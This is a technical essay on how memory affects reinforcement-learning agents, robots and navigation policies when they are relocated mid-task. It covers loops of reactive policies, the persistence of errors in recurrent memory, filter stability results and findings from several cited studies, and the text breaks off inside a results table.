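A new corridor has five cells, with the goal in cell 3. The end cells, 1 and 5, each have a unique sensor reading, but cells 2 and 4 share one. A robot at either end can only turn back, so its only real decision is what to do when it gets the shared reading.

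Suppose it goes right. From cell 2 it reaches the goal in one step. If somebody moves it from cell 2 to cell 4, it moves back and forth between cells 4 and 5 forever, just as it would if it had begun the task in cell 4. If it goes left instead, it reaches the goal from cell 4 but not from cell 2, so no deterministic reactive policy reaches the goal from both.

Tossing a coin gets the robot out of the loop. Half the time, a robot in cell 4 goes left and arrives in one step. Otherwise it spends two steps going to the end and back, and then tosses again. Its expected number of steps $E$ therefore satisfies

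$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(2 + E), \qquad \text{so } E = 3.$$

The same calculation applies in cell 2, where the robot used to need one step. Weighting the coin shortens the average trip from one cell but lengthens it from the other. If the robot goes right with probability $p$, it needs $(2-p)/p$ steps on average from cell 2 and $(1+p)/(1-p)$ from cell 4.

A third robot remembers which end it saw last and drives away from it. After leaving cell 1, it correctly goes right in cell 2. If somebody then moves it to cell 4, it still goes right because its memory is out of date, and it reaches cell 5. There it sees the other end, updates its memory, and drives back to the goal. This takes three steps, instead of the one step it would have taken with a correct memory.

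| Policy | Steps from cell 2, undisturbed | Steps after a move from cell 2 to cell 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reactive, always right | 1 | Never arrives |
| Reactive, even coin | 3 on average | 3 on average |
| Reactive, right with probability 0.9 | 1.2 on average | 19 on average |
| Remembers the last end, memory stale | 1 | 3 |
| Remembers the last end, memory cleared by the move | 1 | 2 on average |

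(The last robot tosses a coin until it has seen an end.)

Even with a stale memory, the memory-based robot does as well on average as the coin-tossing robot. It never needs more than three steps, while the coin-tossing robot needs more than five in one case out of eight. The memory-based robot is usually described as the one that degrades, because the move adds two steps for it and none for the coin-tossing robot. But losing nothing to stale memory doesn't mean a robot performs well, since the robot that always goes right also loses nothing and never arrives.

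In a world with $N$ states and no chance events, any deterministic reactive policy either reaches the goal in fewer than $N$ steps or never reaches it. If the policy returns to a state of the world it has already been in before reaching the goal, it repeats everything that followed, so it never reaches the goal.

Michael Littman's *Memoryless Policies* (1994) showed that finding the best deterministic reactive policy for a partially observable problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) showed that a policy that chooses at random can be better than the best deterministic one by an arbitrarily large margin. It also showed that even the best random policy can fall arbitrarily far short of what an agent could achieve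 if it observed the true state. The five-cell corridor is an example of the gap between random and deterministic policies, since the random policy takes three steps there and the deterministic one never finishes. A longer corridor shows the gap between random policies and an agent that observes the true state. A robot that tosses a fair coin in every cell needs $d^2$ steps on average to get out of a dead end $d$ cells deep. For ten cells that is 100 steps, compared with ten for a robot that knows the way out.

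### Loops and dead ends in trained agents

Trained robots get caught in the same loops even when nobody moves them. In *RoboMemArena*, Lei, Song and colleagues (2026) built 26 simulated robot-arm tasks that average more than 1,000 steps each. By their count, 104 of the 151 subtasks need information missing from the current camera image. One policy they tested, π0.5, turns the current image and a written instruction into arm movements and keeps no record of earlier events. In tasks with several drawers, it may open and close the first drawer, then open it again, because the scene looks much as it did before. Lei and colleagues did not count how often this happened. On the tasks where objects disappear into drawers and cabinets, π0.5 succeeded 12.7% of the time. Their own system, which stores selected images of important moments, succeeded 27.3% of the time.

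Across all 26 tasks, the reactive policy succeeded 21.5% of the time and Lei and colleagues' system, which has memory, 38.5%. Two other systems with some form of memory did worse than the reactive policy, averaging 16.9% and 15.0%. A window of recent images doesn't help once the relevant moment has passed out of it. When Lei and colleagues removed their system's store of selected images and left only a short window of recent ones, it succeeded on only 6.4% of the tasks with hidden objects.

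A dead end is the navigation equivalent of the closed drawer. Jestel and colleagues trained four versions of their policy on computer-generated maps of four types and tested each version on 1,000 new maps of each type. The first version was the feedforward network. The second replaced that network's three-observation window with a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a common type of recurrent network. The other two versions gave these same networks an extra input, the directions to five waypoints spaced half a metre apart along a route that a path planner had computed from the map.

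| Policy | Success on mazes | Success on all map types |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | 70.3% | 90.2% |
| GRU | 81.0% | 93.5% |
| Feedforward with waypoints | 98.8% | 98.9% |
| GRU with waypoints | 97.0% | 98.3% |

Memory made a large difference only in the mazes, and it added nothing once the robot had the waypoints. A robot at the mouth of a dead end then no longer needs to remember having been inside, because the waypoints in its current observation already direct it elsewhere. In the five-cell corridor, waypoints would make cells 2 and 4 look different. The planner can supply waypoints only if it has a map and the robot's position, so the position tracker, rather than the policy, has to retain information about the past.

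Jestel and colleagues also tested some of the policies on a real robot in a small maze they built in their laboratory. With a feedforward policy, the robot drove into a dead end, came out, headed for the goal, drove into the same dead end again and failed to reach the goal. With the GRU policy, it entered that dead end once, looked briefly into another and then drove to the goal. These were single runs, but they fit the maze figures.

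*Escaping Latent Traps by Remembering* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is a controlled test of whether memory itself gets a stuck agent out. The agent is a planner, not a trained policy. A neural network compresses the current camera image and an image of the goal into two lists of numbers. The planner then searches for a short series of actions that should bring the first list close to the second, carries out the beginning of the best one, and plans again. Since its choice depends only on the current image and the goal, it is reactive in the sense used here. It fails when a wall blocks the way to the goal, because every short plan that leads round the wall first takes the agent further from the goal, so staying put looks better.

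Zhao and colleagues prove that extra computing cannot fully cure this. Suppose that on any one step, the chance of leaving the trap is never more than $\bar q$. Then the probability that the agent is still there after $n$ steps is at least

$$(1 - \bar q)^n.$$

If the agent's chance of escaping is at most $\bar q = 2\%$ per step, it is still trapped after 50 steps at least 36% of the time. If $\bar q = 0$, it stays trapped forever, like the robot shuttling between cells 4 and 5. A larger search may raise $\bar q$, but without memory the agent's chance of escaping on any step cannot exceed $\bar q$, however long it has been stuck.

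Their remedy stores the compressed images of places the agent has visited and adds a penalty to plans that end near one of them. The longer the agent stays in a trap, the more of it carries a penalty, until a plan to leave scores best. They prove that the number of steps spent in the trap has an upper limit under certain conditions, including that the search proposes a way out and that the trap is not too deep.

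One experiment tested whether the memory causes the escape, using 160 moments at which the planner without memory had become trapped, 40 in each of four tasks. Each run was replayed to a point inside the trap and continued from there in three ways: without memory, with the memory of places visited so far, and with a random penalty of the same average size. Switching the memory on multiplied the odds of reaching the goal by 2.80 (95% interval 1.32 to 5.92). The gain came from the two navigation tasks, where success from inside the trap rose from 20% to 38% in one and from 3% to 7% in the other. In the two tasks that involved moving objects, success fell from 33% to 29% in one and stayed at 3% in the other.

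The random penalty cut success in the first navigation task from 20% to 5%. Randomness rescued the robot in the five-cell corridor because one lucky toss was enough, but leaving a deep dead end takes many steps in the right direction. Zhao and colleagues drew a new random penalty each time the agent planned, so it could push the agent towards the exit at one step and back at the next.

### How often memory is needed

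The robot-arm tasks and the mazes were designed to be hard for a reactive policy. In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) tested how many of the standard tasks for teams of learning agents need memory. They trained agents with and without a recurrent memory on 37 scenarios, most of which give each agent only a partial view, under matched conditions and with ten random seeds each. Memory improved performance by a statistically significant amount in 16 scenarios, and reactive policies did about as well in the other 21.

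Five of those 21 come from a cooking game in which every agent sees everything, so memory had nothing to add. One is Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and depend on hints. Memory ought to help there, but the two standard training algorithms did not learn to use it. The comparison therefore measures how much these algorithms gained from memory, and a better algorithm might gain more. Ten seeds may also have been too few to detect a small gain. Even so, the two largest groups of tasks gave clear results, with memory helping in all twelve scenarios based on the combat game StarCraft and in none of the sixteen cooking scenarios.

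*Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (2025) reported that agents can solve many common benchmarks without memory, but that recurrent policies did much better than memoryless ones when a task was changed to depend on the past.

Tessera and colleagues also estimated how much an agent's history $H$ helps predict its action $A$ once the current observation $O$ is known, written $I(H; A \mid O)$. This quantity is zero for a purely reactive policy. In all 37 scenarios, the estimate was higher than the average for data with shuffled actions, though that is a lenient threshold and such estimates are noisy. If the result holds, memory influenced agents' actions in more than half the scenarios without measurably improving their performance. For those tasks, a reactive policy looks like the safer choice, because an agent's memory can be out of date after a relocation.

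### Unfamiliar states

When an agent observes everything relevant, situations that call for different actions always look different, so some reactive policy is right in every state. Training may still fail to find that policy, because an agent learns from the states it visits and visits fewer of them as it improves. A robot that always starts in cell 1 of the 20-cell corridor and has learned to stop at cell 17 rarely visits cells 18 to 20. If somebody puts it in cell 19, it may drive the wrong way even though it reads its position correctly.

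Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, sorted states by whether and how an agent could reach them. "On-policy" states are those the agent encounters when it follows its own policy. "Off-policy" states are those it could reach by acting differently. "Unreachable" states are valid, but no series of actions leads to them from the starting point used in training.

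Their example of an unreachable state came from Amidar, a video game like Pac-Man in which the player earns points by walking along the lines of a grid to fill them in. They rebuilt the game so they could edit its state, and trained a deep Q-network, which estimates the future reward of each action from the screen image. Then they started the trained agent from its usual position with one line segment already filled in. This put the agent slightly closer to finishing the level, but its score fell by an order of magnitude.

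Relocation can easily produce states that a policy has never seen, because many agents leave traces as they move. In Amidar, the player fills in lines as it travels along them. If somebody moved the player to a far corner of an untouched grid, the screen would show it there with no lines filled, which could not happen in normal play. A policy without memory would have no record of its earlier position to conflict with the new one, but it would never have seen such a screen.

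Off-policy states are easier to produce. Witty and colleagues list three ways: making the agent take some random actions, starting it from a position a human player reached, or starting it halfway through another agent's run. Researchers had tested Atari agents from human starting positions since at least 2015, when Nair and colleagues did so to find out whether an agent had learned the game or only memorised a good sequence of moves from the usual start.

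In the most thorough test of this kind, agents took over partway through other agents' runs. For *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023) trained 160 agents, each to control one of four simulated bodies: a humanoid, a two-legged walker, a one-legged hopper or a four-legged "ant". They used four groups of training methods and trained ten agents per group for each body. Every agent then took over from every other agent trained on the same body, which they called "strangers". They recorded 200 runs by each stranger, kept the 100 best and picked five moments from each. The new agent had to continue from each of these moments without falling over.

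A good agent had gone on to do well from each starting state, so success was possible even when the new agent fell. The table gives the failure rates for two common training methods, soft actor-critic (SAC) and proximal policy optimization (PPO), when both agents had trained by the same method and differed only in their random seed.

| Body | SAC: stranger carries on | SAC: newcomer takes over | PPO: stranger carries on | PPO: newcomer takes over |
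|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 0.9% | 38.0% | 3.9% | 81.6% |
| Two-legged walker | 0.8% | 26.9% | 0.0% | 70.1% |
| One-legged hopper | 0.4% | 32.6% | 0.9% | 56.5% |
| Four-legged ant | 0.6% | 2.7% | 1.0% | 3.5% |

Only the ant, which is hard to tip over, coped well. Agents also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 34 percentage points for SAC on the humanoid. Videos showed that each humanoid agent had learned to balance by holding its upper body in a particular posture, which differed between agents. An agent taking over from another therefore had to move the body into its own posture first, and it often fell while doing so. When Lan and colleagues plotted the states that six humanoid agents passed through, the six sets of states barely overlapped.

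Lan and colleagues also tested methods that train agents to withstand small errors in their observations, but these did no better overall. On the walker, agents trained this way failed in 76% of takeovers from other agents trained the same way. Tolerating small observation errors is a different skill from handling an unfamiliar situation that the agent observes correctly.

SAC agents learn to estimate how much reward they can expect from a state, and this estimate gives some warning of failure. On the humanoid, it averaged 590 in an agent's own states, 305 in other agents' states that it survived, and 103 in those where it fell.

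Lan and colleagues propose a remedy that uses this signal. They first tried the obvious approach of starting some training runs from the states of strangers trained beforehand. With a single stranger, the humanoid's failure rate rose from 38.0% to 55.7%, perhaps because the agent learned to cope only with that stranger. With eight strangers, the rate fell to 11.4%, but training eight extra agents to improve one takes a lot of compute.

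Their cheaper method, self-trajectory augmentation, gets its unfamiliar states from the agent's own past. An agent's way of moving changes during training, so its earlier self is a kind of stranger. The method works like this:

1. During training, it stores states after which the agent collected plenty of reward over the next 50 steps, since the agent could evidently handle them at the time.
2. Some new runs begin from the normal start. For the others, it draws a few stored states at random.
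3. It picks the one for which the agent's current reward estimate is lowest, meaning the one the agent has probably forgotten how to handle.
4. The agent plays a short run from there and learns from the result as usual.

With the same amount of training as before, the failure rate with SAC strangers fell from 38.0% to 5.8% for the humanoid, from 26.9% to 7.3% for the walker, and from 32.6% to 9.8% for the hopper. Performance from the normal start did not drop. Much of the improvement came from picking the state with the lowest estimate. Picking stored states at random lowered the humanoid's failure rate only to 19.7%. The hardest strangers remained a problem. With humanoids trained by one of the robust methods, the failure rate fell from 83.8% but was still 25.2%.

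The relay is a severe test of relocation in one way, because it changes the position and speed of every joint at once, whereas a robot that someone carries into the next room and sets down gently still has its limbs where they were. But it is also mild, because Lan and colleagues used only starting states from successful runs, and people who move a robot don't check whether it could succeed from its new state.

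Practice in more states may help an agent even in places that training could never reach. *Explore-Go* (2024) argues that an agent trained only along its own best routes can come to rely on accidental patterns, such as a background colour that happens to match a certain action there. If the agent also has to act well elsewhere, the colour stops predicting the action, and the agent has to rely on patterns that still hold in new places.

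The newer navigation results from Jestel and colleagues fit this, and also separate the effect of unfamiliar maps from the difficulty of dead ends. In another experiment, they trained a feedforward policy only on open spaces with scattered obstacles. It succeeded on 99.5% of new maps of the same type but only 3.3% of mazes. In the rest of the mazes, it drove straight at the goal and hit a wall. A policy trained on all four map types hit a wall in only 4.2% of mazes but ran out of time in 19.1%, and a policy trained only on mazes ran out of time in 22.1%. Training on mazes taught both policies to avoid walls, but they still couldn't find the way round in about a fifth of mazes.

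## How long does wrong information stay in a learned memory?

In the maze experiments, a recurrent network helped the robot by retaining information from its earlier observations. After a relocation, the network retains this information just as well, even though some of it is now wrong. How long the error lasts depends first on the network's rule for updating its memory.

### Two copies of one network

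A recurrent network computes each new hidden state from the previous one and the latest input:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$$

The input $x_t$ contains the new observation and often the last action. To find out how long an error lasts, we can compare two copies of the network that have the same weights and receive the same inputs. One starts with the right hidden state and the other with a wrong one. The error lasts until the two hidden states are nearly equal.

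The update is a contraction if every step shrinks the gap between any two hidden states by at least a fixed factor $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

$$\lVert f(h, x) - f(h', x) \rVert \le \lambda\, \lVert h - h' \rVert$$

After $t$ steps, at most $\lambda^t$ of the original gap remains. Such a network has a fading memory, meaning that each observation has less influence as new ones arrive.

The simplest example is a running average, $h_t = a\,h_{t-1} + (1-a)\,x_t$, with $a$ between 0 and 1. Subtracting one copy from the other cancels the shared inputs, which leaves

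$$h_t - h'_t = a^t\,(h_0 - h'_0).$$

| Memory | Error left after 10 observations | Error left after 100 | Observations until less than 5% is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window of the last four observations | None | None | 4 |
| Running average, $a = 0.9$ | 35% | 0.003% | 29 |
| Running average, $a = 0.99$ | 90% | 37% | 299 |
| Count of doors passed | All | All | Never |

The count in the last row belongs to the door-counting robot. If two copies of the robot start with counts that differ by two and pass the same doors, their counts will always differ by two.

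A correct observation also keeps a fraction $a^t$ of its original weight after $t$ steps. With $a = 0.99$, an observation from 100 steps ago still has 37% of its original weight, whether or not it is still true. Raising $a$ so that the agent can use older information therefore makes wrong information last longer too. The window drops wrong information after four new observations, but it drops useful information just as quickly.

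### Gates and switches

A gate loosens this trade-off. It is a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes at every step, and it determines how much of the old memory to overwrite. In the minimal GRU, a simplified version of the gated recurrent unit, each element of the hidden state follows

$$h_t = (1 - z_t)\,h_{t-1} + z_t\,\tilde{h}_t,$$

where the gate $z_t$ and the new content $\tilde{h}_t$ both depend on the current input. The fixed $a$ has become $1 - z_t$, which can differ from step to step, and the share of an error that survives is the product of these factors. Suppose the gate is 0.01 in a bare corridor and 0.96 when the robot passes a room number. After 100 steps of bare corridor, 37% of an error is left, and a single room number then cuts it to about 1.5%.

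The network learns from its training episodes which observations should open the gate. If nobody moved the agent during those episodes, the network was not trained to clear its memory when the surroundings stop matching it. A single layer of the minimal GRU could not learn this even with such training, because its gate depends only on the input and so cannot respond to a conflict between input and memory. The gate of a standard GRU can respond to such a conflict because it also depends on the old hidden state.

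Recurrent networks can also store a fact like a switch. Take a single unit with the update $h_t = \tanh(2h_{t-1} + x_t)$. While the input is zero, any positive value settles at about 0.96 and any negative value at about −0.96, and it stays there. A robot could use this unit to remember indefinitely which of two trays it took a block from. Two copies of the unit converge within a few steps if they start on the same side of zero, and otherwise never do. Flipping a stored 0.96 to negative in one step takes an input below about −1.92. In this kind of memory, the size of an error matters more than its age. A small error vanishes almost at once, but one that crosses zero lasts until an observation is strong enough to reverse it.

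### Why a predictable world favours slow forgetting

In *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) show the drawback of choosing a memory that forgets quickly. They study how well memories with a linear update, such as the running average, can track a hidden state. In their nearly deterministic world, each state has one usual successor, and a small number $\varepsilon$ sets how often a different state follows.

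Their filter keeps a score for every state and takes the state with the highest score as its estimate. Leaving aside states that the world passes through only briefly, the update is

$$w_k = (1-\delta)\,P\,w_{k-1} + \delta\,\log p(y_k \mid \cdot).$$

The matrix $P$ moves each score to the usual next state, and the last term is the log-likelihood of the new observation $y_k$ in every state. With $\delta = 1$, the filter uses only the latest observation, as a reactive policy does, and with $\delta = 0$ it ignores all new observations.

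In the two-place example from robotics, readings favour the true place by 9 to 1 and the motion model has no jumps. The exact filter adds up the evidence, whereas the linear filter averages it, so the linear filter's log-odds can never exceed $\log 9$. After a move, the linear filter favours the new place as soon as less than half of the old average is left. That takes 7 readings with $\delta = 0.1$ and 69 with $\delta = 0.01$, however long the robot had been tracking its position. The smaller $\delta$ works better while nobody moves the robot, because it takes a much longer run of bad readings to make the filter favour the wrong place.

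Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues prove that their filter's long-run error rate falls towards zero like $\varepsilon \log(1/\varepsilon)$ as the world becomes more predictable, the same rate as the best possible nonlinear filter. They also find that the filter needs eigenvalues closer to the unit circle when the world is less random. An eigenvalue is a factor by which the update multiplies some pattern in the memory, and a pattern with an eigenvalue of size 1 never fades. In this filter, making $\delta$ smaller moves the eigenvalues towards the unit circle.

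A second filter, built for a fully deterministic world, reproduces the exact belief and has every eigenvalue on the unit circle. A wrong starting value would never fade from it, so an added term cancels the error at the first step. That term does not correct for a relocation halfway through a run, so the filter can only outweigh the old scores with new evidence.

Relocation is a departure from the usual rule. If it never happens in training, $\varepsilon$ is smaller in training than in use, and the memory that works best in training corrects itself slowly. This is an inference from ideal filters, and training may not find the best memory. But Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues note that many successful linear networks weight old and new information by $1-\delta$ and $\delta$.

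### When a wrong memory changes what the agent observes

So far both copies of the network have received the same inputs. In a real run, a wrong memory can change the agent's actions, and the actions change what it observes next.

Suppose a guard robot has to stay in whichever wing it started in. The walls are red in the west wing and blue in the east wing. The robot's memory is a running average with $a = 0.9$ that counts red as +1 and blue as −1. The robot goes to the west wing, or stays there, if the average is positive. Otherwise it goes to the east wing or stays there. It started in the east wing, so its average has settled at −1. A fault then changes the average to +1.

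If the robot received readings recorded by a healthy robot in the east wing, its average would turn negative after seven readings. When it chooses its own actions, however, it heads for the west wing. If it arrives within six readings, its average is still positive, the red walls push the average back towards +1, and the robot stays in the wrong wing permanently. Although the update is a contraction, the faulty robot's memory then ends up as far from a healthy robot's as it was at the start. If the trip takes longer, the average turns negative on the way and the robot goes back. With $a = 0.99$, the robot would need 69 readings in the east to correct itself, and it would probably have left by then.

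Quick forgetting is a drawback if somebody carries a healthy guard robot into the west wing. Its memory of where it belongs is still correct, but the red walls mislead it. It has to get back within six readings when $a = 0.9$, or within 68 when $a = 0.99$, to avoid mistaking the west wing for the place it belongs.

Acting on a wrong memory can also speed up recovery. In the five-cell corridor, the robot's memory of the last end it had seen was a switch, which never fades by itself. When the memory was wrong, the robot drove the wrong way and reached the other end, which corrected the memory. Convergence under shared inputs is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for recovery.

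### When an exact belief forgets a wrong start

Mathematicians have worked out when a wrong initial belief stops mattering for agents that compute an exact belief with the Bayes filter. This property is called filter stability. *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (2026) describes a stable filter as one that "forgets its initialisation", meaning that different initial beliefs become close as the filter processes the same actions and observations. This happens either because the observations are informative enough to reveal the true state, or because the world moves so randomly that the starting point soon stops mattering.

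Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, prove a result of the first kind. They call a problem $\gamma$-observable if, for any two beliefs $b$ and $b'$,

$$\lVert \mathbb{O}^\top b - \mathbb{O}^\top b' \rVert_1 \ge \gamma\, \lVert b - b' \rVert_1.$$

Here $\mathbb{O}^\top b$ is the distribution of readings that an agent with belief $b$ would expect, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up the absolute differences. Under this condition, beliefs that differ a lot must predict clearly different readings. A sensor that reports the true state half the time and a random state otherwise has $\gamma = 1/2$.

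Now run two filters on the same observations. One starts with the correct belief $b_0$, and the other starts with the uniform belief $b'_0$, which gives all $S$ states the same probability. After $t$ steps, the expected distance between them satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert b_t - b'_t \rVert_1 \le (1-\gamma^4)^t\, S.$$

For 20 cells and the half-random sensor, the factor per step is 15/16. The largest possible distance is 2, and the bound falls below 5% of that after 83 steps. This is an upper limit, so a real filter may be much quicker. The result holds however the world moves and whatever policy the robot follows. The guard robot's actions kept it from correcting its belief, but under these conditions no policy can do that.

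Neither the corridor robot nor the guard robot meets the condition, though. The door sensor gives the same reading at cells 4 and 9, so certainty of being at either cell predicts the same reading, and $\gamma$ is zero. Golowich and colleagues point out that the condition requires at least as many possible readings as states. The guard robot can see which wing it is in, but it cannot learn where it started from anything it sees.

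McDonald and Yüksel (2019), in *Exponential Filter Stability via Dobrushin's Coefficient*, give a condition that also takes account of random movement. The Dobrushin coefficient $\delta(T)$ measures how much the distributions of the next state overlap for the two starting states where they overlap least. It is 1 if the next state does not depend on the current one and 0 if some two states never lead to the same place. $\delta(Q)$ measures the same overlap for sensor readings. The expected gap between the two beliefs then shrinks exponentially whenever

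$$(1-\delta(T))\,(2-\delta(Q)) < 1.$$

The first factor accounts for random movement, which blurs both beliefs and brings them closer together. The second can be larger than 1 because a new reading can move the beliefs further apart. In one of their examples with three states, two beliefs are 0.30 apart before a reading and 0.37 apart on average after it, because the two filters combine the same reading with different starting beliefs.

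A robot in the corridor that always moves one cell fails this condition, since cells 2 and 12 never lead to the same cell and $\delta(T)$ is zero. If the robot instead jumps to a random cell with probability $j$ at every step, then $\delta(T) = j$. With a door sensor that is wrong a tenth of the time, $\delta(Q)$ is 0.2, and the condition holds only if $j$ is above 0.44, which is more random jumping than any useful robot would do. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the filter may well recover even when the condition fails.

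Both results assume that the world moves as the filter's model predicts, and relocation breaks that assumption. We can still treat the moment after the move as a new start, with the model correct from then on and a starting belief that puts nearly all its probability on the wrong place. The bound of Golowich and colleagues does not cover this case, because their second filter starts from the uniform belief. It does cover a robot that has noticed the move and spread its probability evenly over the map, as the SLAP system nearly did. McDonald and Yüksel allow other wrong starting beliefs, as long as these give some probability to every state where the agent could really be. Neither theorem covers a belief that gives the new place no probability.

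Informative sensors also reduce the need for a long memory. *Learning in Observable POMDPs, without Computationally Intractable Oracles* (2022) restates the result in terms of a window of recent steps. In a $\gamma$-observable problem, a belief computed from only the last $L$ steps is close to the belief computed from the whole history, if $L$ is large enough. If an agent kept only those steps, a single relocation could distort its belief for at most $L$ steps.

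### One bad frame

A trained network gives no such guarantee, because nobody knows in advance which observations it will retain. *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade* examines this with ten small video games. Each game has two versions with the same rules and the same five actions. One version shows everything the player needs on the screen, while the other hides some of it. In Breakout, for example, the ball disappears. The experimenters trained policies with seven kinds of memory on both versions, with five random seeds each, plus a policy without memory for comparison.

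The pairs separate two effects that a single score combines. The "observability gap" is how much a policy with memory drops in score when information is hidden. The "memory bias" is how much adding memory changes the score when nothing is hidden and memory has no use. The scores below come from the easy version of Battleship, where the player searches for hidden ships.

| Policy | Everything visible | Partly hidden |
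|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Linear recurrent unit (LRU) | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Minimal GRU | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Transformer | 0.20 | 0.13 |

The LRU, a linear network like those that Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues analyse, scores almost as well when information is hidden as when it is visible. In a navigation game, however, hiding information lowers its score on the easy version from 0.91 to 0.44. Adding a transformer lowered the Battleship score by 0.50 even when everything was visible, which must be because the transformer is hard to train.

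The experimenters then measured which past observations influence a policy. At the end of an episode, they calculated how sensitive the network's estimate of future reward was to small changes in each earlier image. They scaled these sensitivities to add up to one, then averaged them over many episodes to get what they call the recall density. In every game, and with every kind of memory, the density was spread over the whole episode, even when everything was visible. The final third of the episode should then have accounted for all of the density, because the current image contained everything the policy needed. The experimenters call this spread "value smearing". It remained when they trained the network to predict only the immediate reward, and it also appeared with two other training algorithms, PPO and deep Q-learning.

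Smearing may not hurt a policy in familiar situations, where the irrelevant images look much as they did in training. To test an unfamiliar situation, the experimenters recorded an episode of CartPole, a game of balancing a pole on a cart. They added strong random noise to one image and ran the network on the recording again. The later images were unchanged, so any difference in the network's later choices came from the noise.

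This is the two-copies comparison on a trained network, and the copies had not converged. After 50 steps, and after 100, the noise could still change which action the network rated highest. An error that shrank by 10% a step would be down to 0.003% of its original size after 100 steps, so some part of the memory probably decays much more slowly. The experimenters found similar effects with PPO and deep Q-learning, and with a GRU and a linear transformer in place of the LRU.

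The first version of the paper, from 2025, described the test as a proof of concept, and in its 100-step example the noise altered the estimated rewards but not the action. The 2026 version covers more networks and algorithms, but it still shows only what can happen in chosen episodes, not how often it happens or how many points the agent loses. If two actions were nearly tied, a very small disturbance can also change which one is rated best. Because the recording was fixed, the network couldn't see the effects of its own mistakes, such as the pole tilting, and react to them.

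The 2025 version also suggests that a policy with a window of recent frames, or a transformer, may be harder to disturb this way, because the bad image eventually drops out of its context. This takes longer when the context is longer.

### Memories that return to a cycle

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable result in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*. They trained recurrent policies on mazes and on Procgen, a set of video games with randomly generated levels. The mazes were ten-by-ten grids, and the agent could see only the three-by-three block around it. The agent played several episodes in the same maze. Each time it reached the goal, it returned to the start with its hidden state intact, so it could use what it had learned about the maze on the next attempt.

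Li and colleagues found that after a few episodes, the agent settled on a route and its hidden state began retracing the same closed loop in every episode. This happened in simple recurrent networks, GRUs and Mamba, a recent linear recurrent design, and with two very different training methods. They then disturbed either the agent's situation in the environment or its hidden state. In most cases, the hidden state left the loop for a while and then returned to it.

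To measure this, they ran each policy twice, the second time from a slightly altered state, and tracked the gap between the two runs for 1,000 steps. The gap usually shrank in trained policies, but it grew in untrained networks with random weights. Because the altered run could act differently and observe different things, this test includes the feedback that the fixed recordings in *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade* leave out.

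The two studies' results are compatible. A gap that shrinks by 1% a step is almost gone after 1,000 steps, but 37% of it is left after 100, which may be enough to change an action. The studies also used different disturbances. An image full of noise is unlike anything in training, whereas Li and colleagues began their gap measurements with a tiny change.

Their agents had also practised something close to relocation. At the end of every successful episode, the environment moved them to the same starting place with their memory intact, and this move was part of the task. Starting there repeatedly also gave the memory the same inputs in the same order, which helps return it to its loop. In a single long task, nothing resets the agent like this. Li and colleagues note that they have not tested tasks without episodes.

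Recovery was much slower in two games, Bossfight and Bigfish. In these games, enemies, projectiles and other fish move on their own, so the agent rarely sees the same sequence of images twice. Li and colleagues add that playing these games well mostly means reacting to what is on the screen.

Larger errors can last even when the inputs are right. Li and colleagues recorded the observations from one settled episode and gave a trained GRU 100,000 random hidden states. From each state, they played the recording repeatedly for 1,000 steps. Many of these memories settled into stable loops, but most of the loops produced the wrong actions. Li and colleagues call them "ghost orbits". In a real episode, the wrong actions would lead to different observations and break the loop. The network behaved like the two-sided switch, but with far more than two stable patterns. Their convergence theorem allows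 for this because it applies only within a region where the update is a contraction. The agent might never reach hidden states like these by itself, so the experiment shows that lasting errors are possible but doesn't show how common they are.

In a last experiment, Li and colleagues started an agent's maze episode with the hidden state of an agent that had already settled on a good route there. The agent then needed about 50 steps to explore and settle on a good route, instead of the usual 250 or so. The team had earlier identified the directions in the hidden state that best matched the shape of the route. The agent kept its advantage when they randomised the rest of the hidden state, but lost it when they randomised only those directions.

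The agent therefore lost its head start and little else when its memory was scrambled. A relocated agent may do worse because its intact memory describes a real place in a form that the policy has learned to act on. The agent may follow that memory for some time before an observation leads it to explore.

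## What happens when trained agents are moved during a task?

Experimenters can measure how much an outdated memory hurts a trained agent's performance by moving the agent during a task and counting how often it still reaches its goal. *StratXplore* (2024) did this with agents that had five different kinds of memory.

### Moving an agent that follows directions

The agents follow written directions through a building. A typical instruction is to go down the hallway with the pictures on the left, then enter the toilet. The building is represented as a network of viewpoints. At each one, the agent receives a panoramic image, a depth map, and its own position and heading. It then moves to a neighbouring viewpoint or stops, and succeeds if it stops within three metres of the goal.

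The agents store the past in different ways:

- The recurrent agent keeps a hidden state.
- The hierarchical agent is a transformer with a layered record of earlier views.
- The topological agent builds a network of the places it has visited and those it has seen but not yet visited.
- The topological-metric agent adds a grid map of its immediate surroundings.
- The StratXplore agent extends the topological-metric one. It also records how promising each unvisited place looked and which objects were visible there, and it uses this record to choose where to go when it seems to have gone wrong.

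The experimenters moved each agent to four kinds of destination, which they ranked from easiest to hardest. Each pair of numbers in the table is the success rate followed by SPL. The first column shows undisturbed performance, and the others show the change in percentage points after the move.

| Memory | Undisturbed | Place already visited | Place on the correct route | Within three steps of its path | Random place close to the route |
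|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 63, 57 | −9, −17 | −6, −11 | −12, −17 | −30, −36 |
| Hierarchical | 66, 61 | −9, −14 | −7, −11 | −8, −10 | −24, −30 |
| Topological | 72, 60 | −7, −10 | +2, +1 | −3, −7 | −22, −25 |
| Topological-metric | 75, 64 | −5, −7 | +1, +1 | −4, −4 | −18, −21 |
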